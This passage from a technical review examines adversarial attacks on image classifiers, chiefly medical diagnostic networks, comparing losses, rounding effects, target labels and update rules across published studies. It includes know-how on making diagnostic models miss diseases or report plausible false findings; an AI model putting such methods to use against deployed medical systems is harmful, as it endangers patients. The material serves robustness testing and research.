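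*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) argues that this mismatch undermines adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images. If the attacker in training maximises a stand-in for the error, the attacks may be weak, and the trained network is not guaranteed to be robust. The paper proposes separate objectives for the attacker and the defender. It reports that the resulting attack, BETA, gives almost the same robustness estimates as AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. The work is also a chapter of Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). There BETA used 30 iterations and one restart, while AutoAttack used 100 iterations and five restarts, so an attack with a better-matched objective can need much less computation.

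### With two classes, most losses give the same attack

Many medical tasks have only two classes. The sum in the cross-entropy gradient then has a single term:

∇(−log p_y) = p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y)

where j is the only wrong class. The margin gradient is ∇z_j − ∇z_y. The two are parallel, and since p_j is positive, every pixel has the same sign in both. FGSM and PGD therefore produce the same image whichever loss they follow, as long as they start from the same point and the arithmetic is exact. The same is true of any loss that depends only on the difference z_j − z_y and rises with it, including the class probability. It isn't true of the raw logit.

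Ma and colleagues' results fit this closely. Their PGD and CW attacks differed only in the loss, and the resulting accuracies were identical on the two-class chest X-ray task and differed by one image on the skin lesions. For two-class tasks, these figures are close to a repeat of one attack, although they are sometimes read as showing that two different attacks both defeat medical networks.

### Where rounding separates them

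Computers store numbers with limited precision, which can break the equivalence. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest number above 1 is about 1.00000012. Any value between the two is rounded to one or the other.

To compute the softmax, software subtracts the largest logit from every logit, takes exponentials, and divides each by their sum. With two classes and a logit gap of m in favour of the true class, the sum is 1 + e^(−m). Once m exceeds 16.64, e^(−m) is less than half the distance from 1 to the next 32-bit number, so the sum rounds to exactly 1. At a gap of 17, for example, the software computes p_y = 1 and p_j = 0.00000004. The value of p_j is accurate because 32-bit numbers can represent values this small. The true class's factor, p_y − 1, should be −0.00000004 but comes out as zero.

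In a network with two logits, the computed gradient is then p_j ∇z_j instead of p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y), so the attack raises the wrong logit without accounting for the effect on the true one. If brightening a pixel raises the wrong logit by 0.2 and the true logit by 0.5, the attack should darken the pixel, but the rounded gradient makes it brighten the pixel instead.

In practice the damage may be small, because when a two-class network is trained with cross-entropy, each training example changes the two sets of final-layer weights by equal and opposite amounts. The two logits therefore tend to become nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so raising one lowers the other.

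A network with a single sigmoid output has only one logit, z, from which it computes the disease probability p. If the disease is present, the gradient of the cross-entropy is (p − 1)∇z. At a logit of 17, the usual calculation rounds p to 1, and the gradient becomes zero. PGD then changes no pixels after any random start, and the test records the image as robust. If the disease is absent, the gradient is p∇z. At a logit of −17, p is 0.00000004, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent, so the attack works normally. Rounding alone would therefore make the network look more resistant to attacks that cause missed diagnoses than to attacks that cause false alarms.

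An attack that follows the margin avoids this problem, because for a diseased image it just lowers z. If the software requires two logits, a tester can supply −z/2 and z/2, which still differ by z and keep a usable gradient. Supplying 0 and z does not help, because the only remaining weight in the gradient falls on the constant 0.

A gap of 17 corresponds to a probability of about 99.999996%. The Finlayson chest X-ray model's average confidence on clean images, 96.1%, corresponds to a gap of only 3.2. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic should therefore affect few images, unless a network is extremely overconfident. In 16-bit arithmetic, which some developers use to save memory, the sum rounds to 1 at a gap of 7.6, or 99.95%. Anyone testing a network at that precision should compute the loss in a more precise format.

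### How much rounding matters in tests

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the weakness of cross-entropy attacks to floating-point errors in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. They rewrite the gradient in terms of the gaps between neighbouring logits. While the network still classifies the image correctly, the term that closes the gap between the top two classes has weight 1 − p_y. When that weight is tiny, a fixed rounding error is large by comparison.

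They also calculate that the exponentials themselves round to zero at logit gaps of about 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. This too removes the wrong classes from the gradient.

Their remedy is to rescale the logits before computing the cross-entropy. MIFPE, an earlier loss published by Yu and Xu in 2023, divides all the logits by the gap between the top two, so that the gap becomes 1. The software treats the divisor as a constant when computing gradients. For logits of 12, 2 and 1, this raises the total weight of the wrong classes from 0.00006 to 0.41. The new version, T-MIFPE, recalculates the scale before every step to minimise the bound on the relative error. With two classes, the best gap before the attack succeeds is about 1.28, which leaves little room for improvement on MIFPE's gap of 1.

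Yu and colleagues compared the losses on 30 networks, using 100 steps of PGD with momentum in every case. All the networks had been built to resist attacks, and none read medical images. The figures below are the accuracies that remained, so lower values mean a stronger attack:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust network | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
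| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

The second row shows that cross-entropy can greatly overstate robustness. The network appears to withstand the attack on 79% of images with cross-entropy, but on only 40% with the margin loss. This case is extreme. The margin loss beat cross-entropy on 18 of the 30 networks, usually by one or two percentage points. T-MIFPE beat it on at least 29, and a misprint obscures the remaining result. In the third row, AutoAttack still finds about seven percentage points more errors than T-MIFPE, so changing the loss doesn't replace the variety of attacks in a full suite.

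These results don't show that rounding is the cause, because with three or more classes, rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class gets. For logits of 12, 2 and 1, the runner-up's share of that weight falls from 73% to 52%, which changes the direction of the gradient even in exact arithmetic. Running the plain cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic would separate the two explanations, but the comparison includes no such run. With two classes, as in a yes-or-no diagnosis, rescaling changes only the length of the gradient, so it can help a signed attack only where rounding had spoiled the gradient. The gains in the table therefore can't be used to predict how much rescaling would help with two classes.

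### DLR and yes-or-no diagnoses

DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator contains the third-largest logit. If it used the second-largest instead, the loss for a correctly classified image would be −(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₂), which is always −1, so its gradient would be zero.

The targeted version needs a fourth class. For a target class t, Croce and Hein define it as

−(z_y − z_t) / [z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2]

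They changed the denominator to prevent a similar failure. If the target were the third-ranked class and the denominator were still z₁ − z₃, the loss would again be constant at −1. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this, but the loss then can't be computed for a network with only three classes, such as melanoma, mole and keratosis.

This affects standard test suites such as AutoAttack, which comes from the same paper as DLR. AutoAttack combines one attack that follows cross-entropy, one that follows DLR (the targeted form in the current standard version), and two that work on other principles. On a two-class network, the tester has to leave out the DLR attack or give it a different loss. The obvious replacement is the margin, but with two classes it produces the same signed gradient as cross-entropy. The suite then loses its variety of losses, one of its main strengths, and relies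 on different starting points, step rules and the other two attacks for variety. AutoAttack scores for a pneumonia detector and a CIFAR-10 classifier therefore come from different tests, and a report should state which attacks ran.

Even where DLR can be used, it may not be the best choice. For logits of 12, 2 and 1, its gradient is −0.008 for the true class, 0.091 for the runner-up and −0.083 for the third class. The attack therefore mostly separates the two wrong classes, because the loss rises as the gap between them grows. This may help explain why all 30 networks in the comparison by Yu and colleagues were more accurate under attack with DLR than with the plain margin.

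### Losses for targeted transfer

In a targeted attack, the attacker can raise log p_t, where t is the target class. The gradient is

∇ log p_t = Σ_{j≠t} p_j (∇z_t − ∇z_j)

Here the weights shrink as the attack succeeds. This does no harm in a direct attack, since the network already gives the answer the attacker wanted. In a transfer attack, the victim may need a stronger push than the surrogate did, but the gradient fades once the surrogate is convinced. Three groups have designed losses to prevent this:

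- Po+Trip, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance between the network's output and the target label. This distance grows steeply near the edge of a unit ball, where the label lies, so the gradient does not fade as the output approaches it. A second term, the triplet loss, pushes the output away from the original class.
- Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021) minimise −z_t, the negative raw logit of the target class. Its gradient always has a weight of 1. They also found that targeted attacks need many more steps than untargeted ones.
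- Weng and colleagues (2023) keep the cross-entropy but rescale the logits, either by a fixed temperature or by the gap between the top two. A third variant uses the angle between the image's features and the final-layer weights of the target class.

Dividing by the gap between the top two logits is also the idea behind MIFPE, although the purpose there was to avoid rounding errors.

The gain over cross-entropy can be large. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, computed targeted attacks on four surrogate models and tested each on four victims, using ImageNet-style photographs, 200 steps and a budget of 16 grey levels. The average success rates for randomly chosen target classes were:

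| Surrogate | Cross-entropy | Raw logit | Rescaled logits (Weng) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.1% | 38.6% | 39.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| VGG-16 | 0.2% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

The two newer losses, the raw logit and the rescaled logits, perform about equally well, and neither makes up for a poor surrogate. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, found the same pattern with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Averaged across three victim models, attacks succeeded on 33% of images with cross-entropy, 54% with the raw logit and 55% with the rescaled logits.

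Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report much lower figures in their February benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They attacked 1,000 images with the same budget and 300 steps, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Average success rates were 11.6% for Po+Trip, 14.8% for the raw logit and 14.5% for the losses of Weng and colleagues. These averages include the surrogate itself, which distorts the comparison because Po+Trip fooled it on every image and the other two on only about 57%. Over the other 12 models, five of which have defences, the averages are 4.3%, 11.2% and 11.0% respectively.

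This reverses the order given in the benchmark's discussion, which ranks Po+Trip above the logit losses. It also shows that success on the surrogate poorly predicts success on the victim. The raw logit loss's low success rate on the surrogate may reflect a weakness of all single-logit losses, which can raise the target's logit without making it the largest.

These benchmark results don't include a cross-entropy attack, so they can't confirm the gains that Zeng and colleagues measured. The rest of the attack matters as much as the loss. The raw-logit attack transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 on 61.9% of images for Zeng and colleagues and 22.8% for Wang and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues added random changes to the image at each step, among other aids to transfer, and the two groups may also have used different versions of the networks. In the benchmark, mixing in features from unaltered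 images raised the average success rate to 37.7%, far above the rate for any of the three losses.

All of these experiments used networks with 1,000 classes. With two classes, cross-entropy, the margin loss and the two rescaled losses of Weng and colleagues all produce the same signed steps. Only the raw logit, Po+Trip and the angle-based loss could behave differently, so there is no reason to expect the ranking of the losses on photographs to hold for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

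### A loss designed for medical images

Qi, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks*, argue that FGSM and PGD work inconsistently on medical images because the images are noisy and vary so much between types of scan. Their attack, SMIA, adds a second term to the usual loss:

L = ℓ(f(x + η), y) − α · ℓ(f(x + η), f(x + W∗η))

Here f(x) is the network's prediction, η is the perturbation, and W∗η is the same perturbation after a Gaussian blur. For classification, ℓ is the cross-entropy. The first term, called the deviation term, moves the prediction away from the true label, as in an ordinary attack. The second, called the stabilising term, measures how much the prediction changes when the attacker blurs the perturbation. Because the attacker subtracts this term, the attack favours perturbations that still work after blurring and so depend less on fine pixel detail. The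 first step uses only the deviation term, since there is no perturbation to blur yet. Qi and colleagues then use both terms, with α = 1, and stop after ten steps.

They tested direct attacks on three tasks: grading diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 in retinal photographs, outlining the lungs on CT slices from patients with COVID-19, and locating artefacts such as bubbles and glare in endoscopic images. The retinal photographs came from APTOS-2019 and a sample of the Kaggle set.

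On APTOS-2019, the network graded between 81% and 82% of clean images correctly. The deviation term alone reduced accuracy to 69.35%, PGD to 67.46%, and SMIA to 57.37%. On the Kaggle photographs, accuracy fell from 75.64% to 56.89% under PGD and 51.26% under SMIA. SMIA also reduced lung segmentation accuracy the most, from 87.82% to 60.82%, compared with 69.40% under PGD.

On the endoscopic images, which attack was stronger depended on the measure. DAG, an attack designed for object detectors, reduced mean average precision from 43.36% to 2.71%, slightly below SMIA's 3.47%. SMIA reduced the overlap between the predicted and true boxes more, from 22.86% to 4.80%, compared with 7.62% for DAG. Qi and colleagues also varied α on these images. Mean average precision was 17.28% with no stabilising term, 12.18% at α = 0.75, 3.47% at α = 1 and 4.05% at α = 1.25. The stabilising term clearly strengthened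 the attack, but by how much depends on α, which they tuned on the same data.

Their explanation of why the term helps is less convincing. They argue that it steers the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes, which gives the attack the same target for any network or type of scan. To argue this, they approximate the stabilising term with the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the predicted distribution is to small changes. When all the probabilities are equal, the trace of the Fisher matrix is smallest if expressed in terms of the probabilities (Σ 1/p_k), but largest if expressed in terms of the logits (1 − Σ p_k²). Which effect is stronger depends on how the network responds to the pixels, and they don't account for that. The measurements support a simpler claim, that the perturbation changes direction less from step to step. On APTOS-2019, the share of consecutive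 perturbations pointing in broadly the same direction rose from 90% to 95%.

The results also don't show that medical images need a special loss. PGD left 67% accuracy on APTOS-2019 but 0% on the two-class retinal network of Ma and colleagues, where no other loss could have lowered accuracy further. The two tests differ in the number of classes, the network and the step settings, but the contrast suggests that Qi and colleagues tested SMIA where PGD was unusually weak. On handwritten digits from MNIST, SMIA reduced accuracy to 73.72%, about one percentage point below PGD's 74.88%. Qi and colleagues did not test a margin loss on the five-grade retinal task, where it could have produced different steps from cross-entropy, so it is unclear how much of SMIA's advantage a simpler change of loss would have achieved.

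## The label the attack is aimed at

Every loss contains a label that the attacker has to supply. When the classes are mutually exclusive, there are four common choices. In the table, "the model" means the one whose gradients the attacker uses, which is the victim in a direct attack and a surrogate in a transfer attack.

| Label | What each step does | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
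| True label | Moves away from the correct class | The correct diagnosis |
| Predicted label | Moves away from the class the model gave the unaltered image | The model's first answer |
| Current top class | Moves away from whichever class leads at that step | The model's answer at every step |
| Target class | Moves towards one chosen class | Enough about the case to be sure that the chosen class is wrong |

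*DataCook* (Shang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study of perturbing medical images to protect their copyright, compared the first three. It treats the true label as a theoretical benchmark, because nobody can supply it for new images once a system is in use. That holds for an outsider, but a fraudulent provider who has examined the patient usually knows the diagnosis.

The true and predicted labels differ only for images the model gets wrong. If the model classifies a melanoma as a mole, an attack on the true label pushes the melanoma logit down further and leaves the diagnosis wrong. An attack on the predicted label pushes the mole logit down and may correct the diagnosis.

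Using the true label in an attack can also make a test unreliable when the model has been trained to resist attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), a network trained on FGSM images classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. An FGSM perturbation computed from the true label carries information about that label, and the network had learned to use it. The paper calls this label leaking and recommends using the predicted label instead for one-step attacks.

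### With two classes, every attack has a target

Targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent in two-class tasks, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also states, and the cross-entropy gradients confirm it. If y is the true class and t the other one, then

away from y: ∇(−log p_y) = p_t (∇z_t − ∇z_y)

towards t: ∇(log p_t) = p_y (∇z_t − ∇z_y)

Both probabilities are positive, so the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel. FGSM therefore produces the same image with either gradient, and so does PGD. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* relies on this when it sets the target in its two-class task to 1 − y.

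Targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent only for a single image. Across a collection, an attacker who pushes every image towards "healthy" causes missed diagnoses but no false alarms, while an untargeted attack causes both, and a single accuracy figure does not show this difference.

### Why 20% accuracy can mean complete success

Suppose a two-class model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack on the predicted label changes every one of its answers. The 800 correct answers become wrong and the 200 wrong ones become correct, which leaves an accuracy of 20%. No attack that works from predicted labels alone can change more answers than that. In general, if a is the clean accuracy and the attack changes a share s of the answers, equally often among right and wrong ones, the accuracy under attack is

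r = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s

When s = 1, this gives r = 1 − a. In the study by Shang and colleagues, a breast ultrasound network fell from 80.1% to 18.6%, close to the 19.9% the rule gives.

The rule matters most for weak models. A network with 60% clean accuracy still has 40% after a completely successful attack, so the attack looks mild. An attack on the true label could reduce the same network's accuracy to 0% without changing any more correct answers. The success rate (a − r) / a, which excludes earlier errors, is also wrong here because it is valid only if the attack never corrects an error. For the 80% model it gives (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 75%, when the true figure is 100%. Testers can avoid the problem by counting changed answers, or by attacking only images the model had classified correctly.

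In a transfer attack, the predicted labels come from the surrogate. If the attack makes the victim give the opposite of the surrogate's original answer for every image, the victim's accuracy becomes 1 minus the surrogate's clean accuracy, regardless of the victim's own clean accuracy. For example, if clean accuracy is 75% for the surrogate and 80% for the victim, the victim's accuracy under attack is 25%.

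With more than two classes, changing every answer leaves an accuracy somewhere between zero and 1 − a. If a network has graded a retina 3 when the true grade is 2, moving away from grade 3 may lead to grade 2, which is correct, or to grade 4, which is still wrong.

### Why following the top class can make an attack oscillate

An attack on the current top class is identical to an attack on the originally predicted label until the model's answer changes. After that, it pushes the image back across the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class model gives an image a disease score of 0.5, where a positive score means disease, and each step moves the score by 0.2. The first three steps take it to 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. "Healthy" is now the top class, so the fourth step lowers the healthy logit and brings the score back to 0.1. The fifth returns it to −0.1, and the score keeps alternating between these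 two values.

This attack's success depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. After ten steps the score is 0.1 and the diagnosis is correct, while after eleven it is −0.1 and the diagnosis is wrong. An attack that kept the predicted label would have reached −1.5 after ten steps, if the budget allowed.

The scheme oscillates because lowering the top class at every step minimises the largest probability, which is smallest when all classes are equally likely. The attack therefore pushes the network towards its most uncertain answer instead of a wrong one. It left the breast ultrasound network with 42.9% accuracy, compared with 18.6% when the attack used the predicted label.

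Stopping at the first misclassification prevents the oscillation, but it leaves the image barely across the decision boundary, so rounding its pixels to whole grey levels may undo the attack. Keeping the original predicted label throughout is simpler and needs no extra information.

Updating the rival class at each step is much less risky than updating the class the attack moves away from. The margin loss updates only the rival class. It always lowers the true class's score, so the attack keeps going in the same overall direction after the prediction changes. *Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis* (2022) describes a similar attack, which at each step picks the wrong class it can reach with the smallest change and stops once the model predicts that class.

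### One fixed target among several classes

With several classes, a targeted attack can't be easier than an untargeted one, because every image that reaches the target class is misclassified, but a misclassified image may not be in the target class. *Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis* points out that a targeted attack can also miss, because raising the target class's score above the original's doesn't control the other scores, and a third class may overtake both.

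Some target classes are harder to reach than others. Some attacks aim for the least likely class, the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that untargeted attacks on datasets with many similar classes may only produce confusions that are easy to cause and fairly harmless. In the transfer experiments of Zeng and colleagues, raw-logit attacks computed on a ResNet-50 reached randomly chosen targets in 38.6% of cases and the least likely class in 25.8%. They attribute many of the failures to the surrogate and victim models using different parts of the image to recognise the target class.

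Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, sent attacked photographs to four commercial image-recognition services and found that targeted algorithms transferred worse than untargeted ones, even when the goal was a particular wrong class. They counted whichever class the surrogate gave the attacked image as the target, which made this goal easier to reach. Their two main targeted algorithms also minimise the size of the perturbation, so smaller changes, rather than the fixed target, may explain the poor transfer. For medical classifiers, *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) reports that networks with several classes lost more accuracy than two-class networks under direct attack, but were much harder to attack without access to the victim model.

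A fixed target can still help an attacker who would accept any error. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain why with a one-dimensional example. In a version with skin lesions, the attacker can brighten or darken a melanoma image by up to one unit, and the mole and keratosis logits both start 0.5 below the melanoma logit. Brightening by one unit leaves the mole logit 0.1 below melanoma, so the classification doesn't change. Darkening by one unit puts keratosis 0.3 above melanoma. If the random starting point is brighter than the original image, mole is the closest rival, so the margin loss keeps brightening the image and the attack fails. This happens for half of all starting points, so an attack with two random starts succeeds only 75% of the time. An attacker who targets mole in one run and keratosis in the other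 always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues prove that for a linear model, running the attack once per wrong class always finds the best attack within the budget. They simulated a million random three-class linear models. The margin loss with two random starts found an error in 96.16% of the models where one was possible. When only one of the two wrong classes was within reach, the rate fell to 92.39%. The margin loss therefore does worst on good classifiers, which have few reachable errors.

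The gain is smaller on real networks. Gowal and colleagues' method, MultiTargeted, runs PGD at least once for each wrong class. With the same amount of computation as ordinary PGD, it lowered the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 44.05% rather than 44.51%, and that of another to 53.07% rather than 53.70%. On an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, ordinary PGD did slightly better, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. That network behaves less linearly near the images, and Gowal and colleagues conclude that many random starts help more there than a choice of targets.

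Running a separate targeted attack for each wrong class takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes but little in medicine, where there are usually fewer classes. Attacking a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 takes only four runs per image. Unlike a single untargeted run, these runs also show which wrong grades the attack can make the classifier output.

### Fixing the target early

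An attacker who can't run a separate attack for every class can start untargeted and then target the class that has come closest. Tariolle and Yger tested this idea in *Opportunistic Target Selection* (May 2026), attacking classifiers of everyday photographs with query attacks, which use the victim's probabilities but not its gradients. To compare loss functions, they used Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that improve the loss. The victim was an ImageNet ResNet-50, and the attack ran for up to 15,000 iterations with changes limited to 8 grey levels. Any wrong class counted as a success.

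| Loss and label | Success rate | Mean iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 85.0% | 2,601 |
| Cross-entropy, class fixed early | 98.0% | 1,791 |
| Cross-entropy, class taken from a trial run | 99.0% | 1,865 |
| Margin, untargeted | 98.7% | 1,453 |
| Margin, class fixed early | 98.7% | 1,583 |

Tariolle and Yger blame the lower success of untargeted cross-entropy on what they call class drift. Lowering the true class's probability doesn't determine which other class gains, so the attack may move towards one class and then switch to another before reaching it. The margin loss already concentrates on the closest rival class, which explains why fixing a target class doesn't improve it.

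Which class an attack targets matters more than whether it commits to one. On the same network, with 10,000 iterations, choosing the target at random reduced Square Attack's success rate from 81% to 53% and that of SimBA, another query attack, from 43% to 14%. Choosing the runner-up class on the unaltered image worked almost as well as waiting, since waiting five iterations before choosing raised Square Attack's success rate only from 96% to 99%.

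There is good reason to doubt that gradient attacks on medical images would gain as much from a fixed target class. Bandits, a query attack that estimates the gradient, did not benefit from one. Its success rate across five networks was 37% without a fixed class and 34% with one. Tariolle and Yger expect less benefit when there are fewer classes, because the probability removed from the true class can move to fewer other classes. With two classes, it can only move to the other class, so there is no drift.

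Tariolle and Yger also found no benefit on adversarially trained networks, where Gowal and colleagues had found a small one. The two results are compatible because MultiTargeted tries every class instead of choosing one, and its gains of about half a percentage point would be too small to detect in Tariolle and Yger's 50 images.

### Chest X-rays with several findings

A network that reports 18 findings separately can give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 different answers, so "wrong" needs a definition. Researchers could count an attack as successful when:

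- at least one finding crosses its threshold;
- the network misses every finding that is really present;
- the most probable finding is no longer a true one;
- the network reports exactly the set of findings the attacker chose.

If a film shows an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, an attack that hides only the fluid succeeds by the first definition but fails by the second. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* uses the second definition in its task with several findings. That definition can't apply to a healthy film, which has no findings to miss, so false alarms need a separate test.

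Flipping every predicted finding makes little sense here, although it is the equivalent of complete success in a two-class task. If the classifier had predicted two findings on a film, it would now predict sixteen, and anyone reading the report would notice.

A more careful attacker chooses a target vector, with a 1 for each finding they want the network to report and a 0 for each they don't. The attack then lowers the summed cross-entropy between the network's output and that vector. To hide only the fluid, the attacker sets fluid to 0, keeps heart enlargement at 1 and copies the network's original answers for the other sixteen findings. Leaving those sixteen out of the loss would give the attack more freedom, but some might cross their thresholds by accident, because all the findings depend on the same feature maps.

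Attacks designed for mutually exclusive classes don't carry over well to classifiers that can predict several findings at once. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) tested three targeted methods on a chest X-ray classifier of this kind, got poor results, and suggests that the methods were either too weak or unsuited to the task. One likely obstacle is that the classifier uses a separate sigmoid for each finding instead of a softmax, so an attack can add pneumonia to the predictions without removing any of the original findings.

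Some diseases often occur together and others rarely do, which also limits which combinations of labels look plausible. Ghamizi and colleagues note that in ChestX-Ray14, infiltration often appears with atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) but rarely with pneumothorax (air around the lung). An attacker adding a finding to an X-ray with infiltration would attract less suspicion by choosing atelectasis. Attacks that ignore these patterns may disturb them. Xu and colleagues counted how often pairs of findings appeared together in the predictions of CheXNet, a chest X-ray network, on 22,433 test images. The findings were more closely linked after the attack, which they connect to the probabilities of different findings becoming similar.

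### Errors that do more harm than others

Ghamizi and colleagues distinguish a miss, where the correct disease is not among the most probable ones, from a misinterpretation, where the most probable disease leads to a wrong diagnosis. They propose judging a misinterpretation by how closely the predicted disease is related to the correct one. Two diseases could count as related if they have similar treatments, belong to the same family of X-ray patterns (consolidation, interstitial disease, nodules or masses, and atelectasis), or often occur together.

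Weighting each kind of error by its severity makes such judgements explicit. Suppose clinicians decide that missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as sending a harmless mole for biopsy. An attack that causes 30 unnecessary biopsies then scores 30 points, and one that hides 10 melanomas scores 100, although it causes a third as many errors. The ranking of attacks depends on the weights, so testers should publish them along with the unweighted error counts.

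The most harmful error, missing a disease, isn't always the easiest to cause. *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (2021) tested attacks that apply one perturbation to every image. Attacks towards the most serious diagnosis succeeded on skin, retinal and chest images, but attacks towards the harmless or normal class succeeded only partly.

### Aiming at unlikely combinations

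Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) based the attack's target on co-occurrence. Their study covered 18 diseases and used three collections (ChestX-Ray14, CheXpert and PadChest, which holds about 160,000 images), with 5,120 test images drawn from each. They used seven networks, six DenseNet-121s trained on different data and one ResNet-50. The untargeted attack was PGD with 25 steps at ε = 1/255.

For the targeted attack, they took the network's most probable finding and looked up how rarely each of the others occurs with it. These rarity values, between 0 and 1, formed the target vector. The attack therefore starts from the predicted label, and the attacker doesn't need to know the diagnosis. The table gives the k-accuracy that remained on ChestX-Ray14 images under direct attack, with cross-entropy as the loss for the targeted attack:

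| Training data | Untargeted, k = 1 | Rare findings, k = 1 | Untargeted, k = 3 | Rare findings, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-Ray14 | 13.78% | 2.69% | 21.41% | 12.43% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 1.19% | 6.28% | 8.19% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 0.19% | 34.94% | 16.50% |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 0.69% | 27.94% | 1.75% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 0.00% | 21.16% | 0.00% |
| Several combined | 4.78% | 3.00% | 32.12% | 11.12% |

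Aiming at rare combinations did more damage in every case except the CheXpert network at k = 3. Ghamizi and colleagues use the untargeted results to dispute earlier reports that PGD succeeds on 100% of chest X-rays. But those reports concerned tasks with exclusive classes, where raising the loss directly lowers the score of the correct class. Here the untargeted attack raised the summed loss over all findings, while the k = 1 result depends only on the top-ranked finding. Much of the apparent robustness disappeared when the attack used a more suitable target.

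Accuracy under attack also depended on the test images. Under the untargeted attack at k = 1, the ChestX-Ray14 network kept 34.38% accuracy on CheXpert images and 3.31% on PadChest images. DenseNet-121 kept more accuracy than ResNet-50 on ChestX-Ray14 images (4.78% against 3.31%) but less on PadChest images (8.62% against 11.44%). Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that combining training collections makes a network less robust. For the untargeted attack, the table supports this at k = 1, where the combined network has the second-lowest accuracy, but not at k = 3, where it has the second-highest.

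Two problems with k-accuracy make all these comparisons uncertain. The published tables don't give it for clean images, so a low figure may partly reflect a network that ranked the findings badly before the attack. Many films also have only one true finding, so at k = 3 the other two places in the "true" top three go to absent findings that tie at zero, and the definition doesn't specify how to break the tie.

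Ghamizi and colleagues also propose a score called RISK, which multiplies the network's output for each finding on the attacked image by that finding's rarity value and adds up the results. None of the standard error measures correlated with RISK, so it captures something they leave out. But rarity is a poor measure of harm. The score counts only findings that the network still reports, so an attack that drove every output to zero would get a RISK of zero, although the network would then miss every disease. RISK would need a separate penalty for missed findings.

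Their recommendations don't depend on that score. They advise researchers to describe a precise and realistic attacker, to state how the surrogate's training data relate to the victim's, and to choose a measure that suits the task. They also recommend identifying the most harmful errors before testing hardened models with strong attacks aimed at those errors, including attacks with larger budgets.

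## The optimiser that updates the pixels

The loss and the label determine the gradient, and the optimiser uses the gradient to update the pixel values. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign. Other update rules keep its size, accumulate it over several steps or average it over nearby images. The choice of rule hardly matters for a direct attack on an undefended network, because almost any iterative rule succeeds. It matters more against defended models, and most in transfer attacks.

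### The update rules

In the table, g is the gradient of the loss at the current image x, α is the step size, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradients of all pixels. After each update, the attacker clips the image to the perturbation budget.

| Rule | Update | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x ← x + αg | Keeps the gradient's size, so a small gradient means a small step |
| Sign (FGSM, BIM, PGD) | x ← x + α sign(g) | Moves every pixel equally far |
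| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁; x ← x + α sign(m) | Follows the accumulated gradient |
| Nesterov (NI-FGSM) | As momentum, with g taken at x + αμm | Uses the gradient slightly further ahead |
| Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | As momentum, with g + V in place of g | Corrects g using nearby images |
| Adam | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g; v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²; x ← x + α m̂/(√v̂ + δ) | Divides each pixel's average gradient by its typical size |
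| Adam-tanh (AI-FGTM) | m ← m + μ₁g; v ← v + μ₂g²; x ← x + α_t tanh(λm/(√v + δ)) | Moves pixels with inconsistent gradients less |
| Auto-PGD | z = clip(x + α sign(g)); x ← x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x_previous) | Halves α when progress stalls |

Adam starts both averages, m and v, at zero. To correct for this, its formula uses m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ) after t steps.

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that the sign rule divides each pixel's gradient by its absolute value, √(g²). Adam divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If both averages contain only the current gradient, Adam becomes the sign rule.

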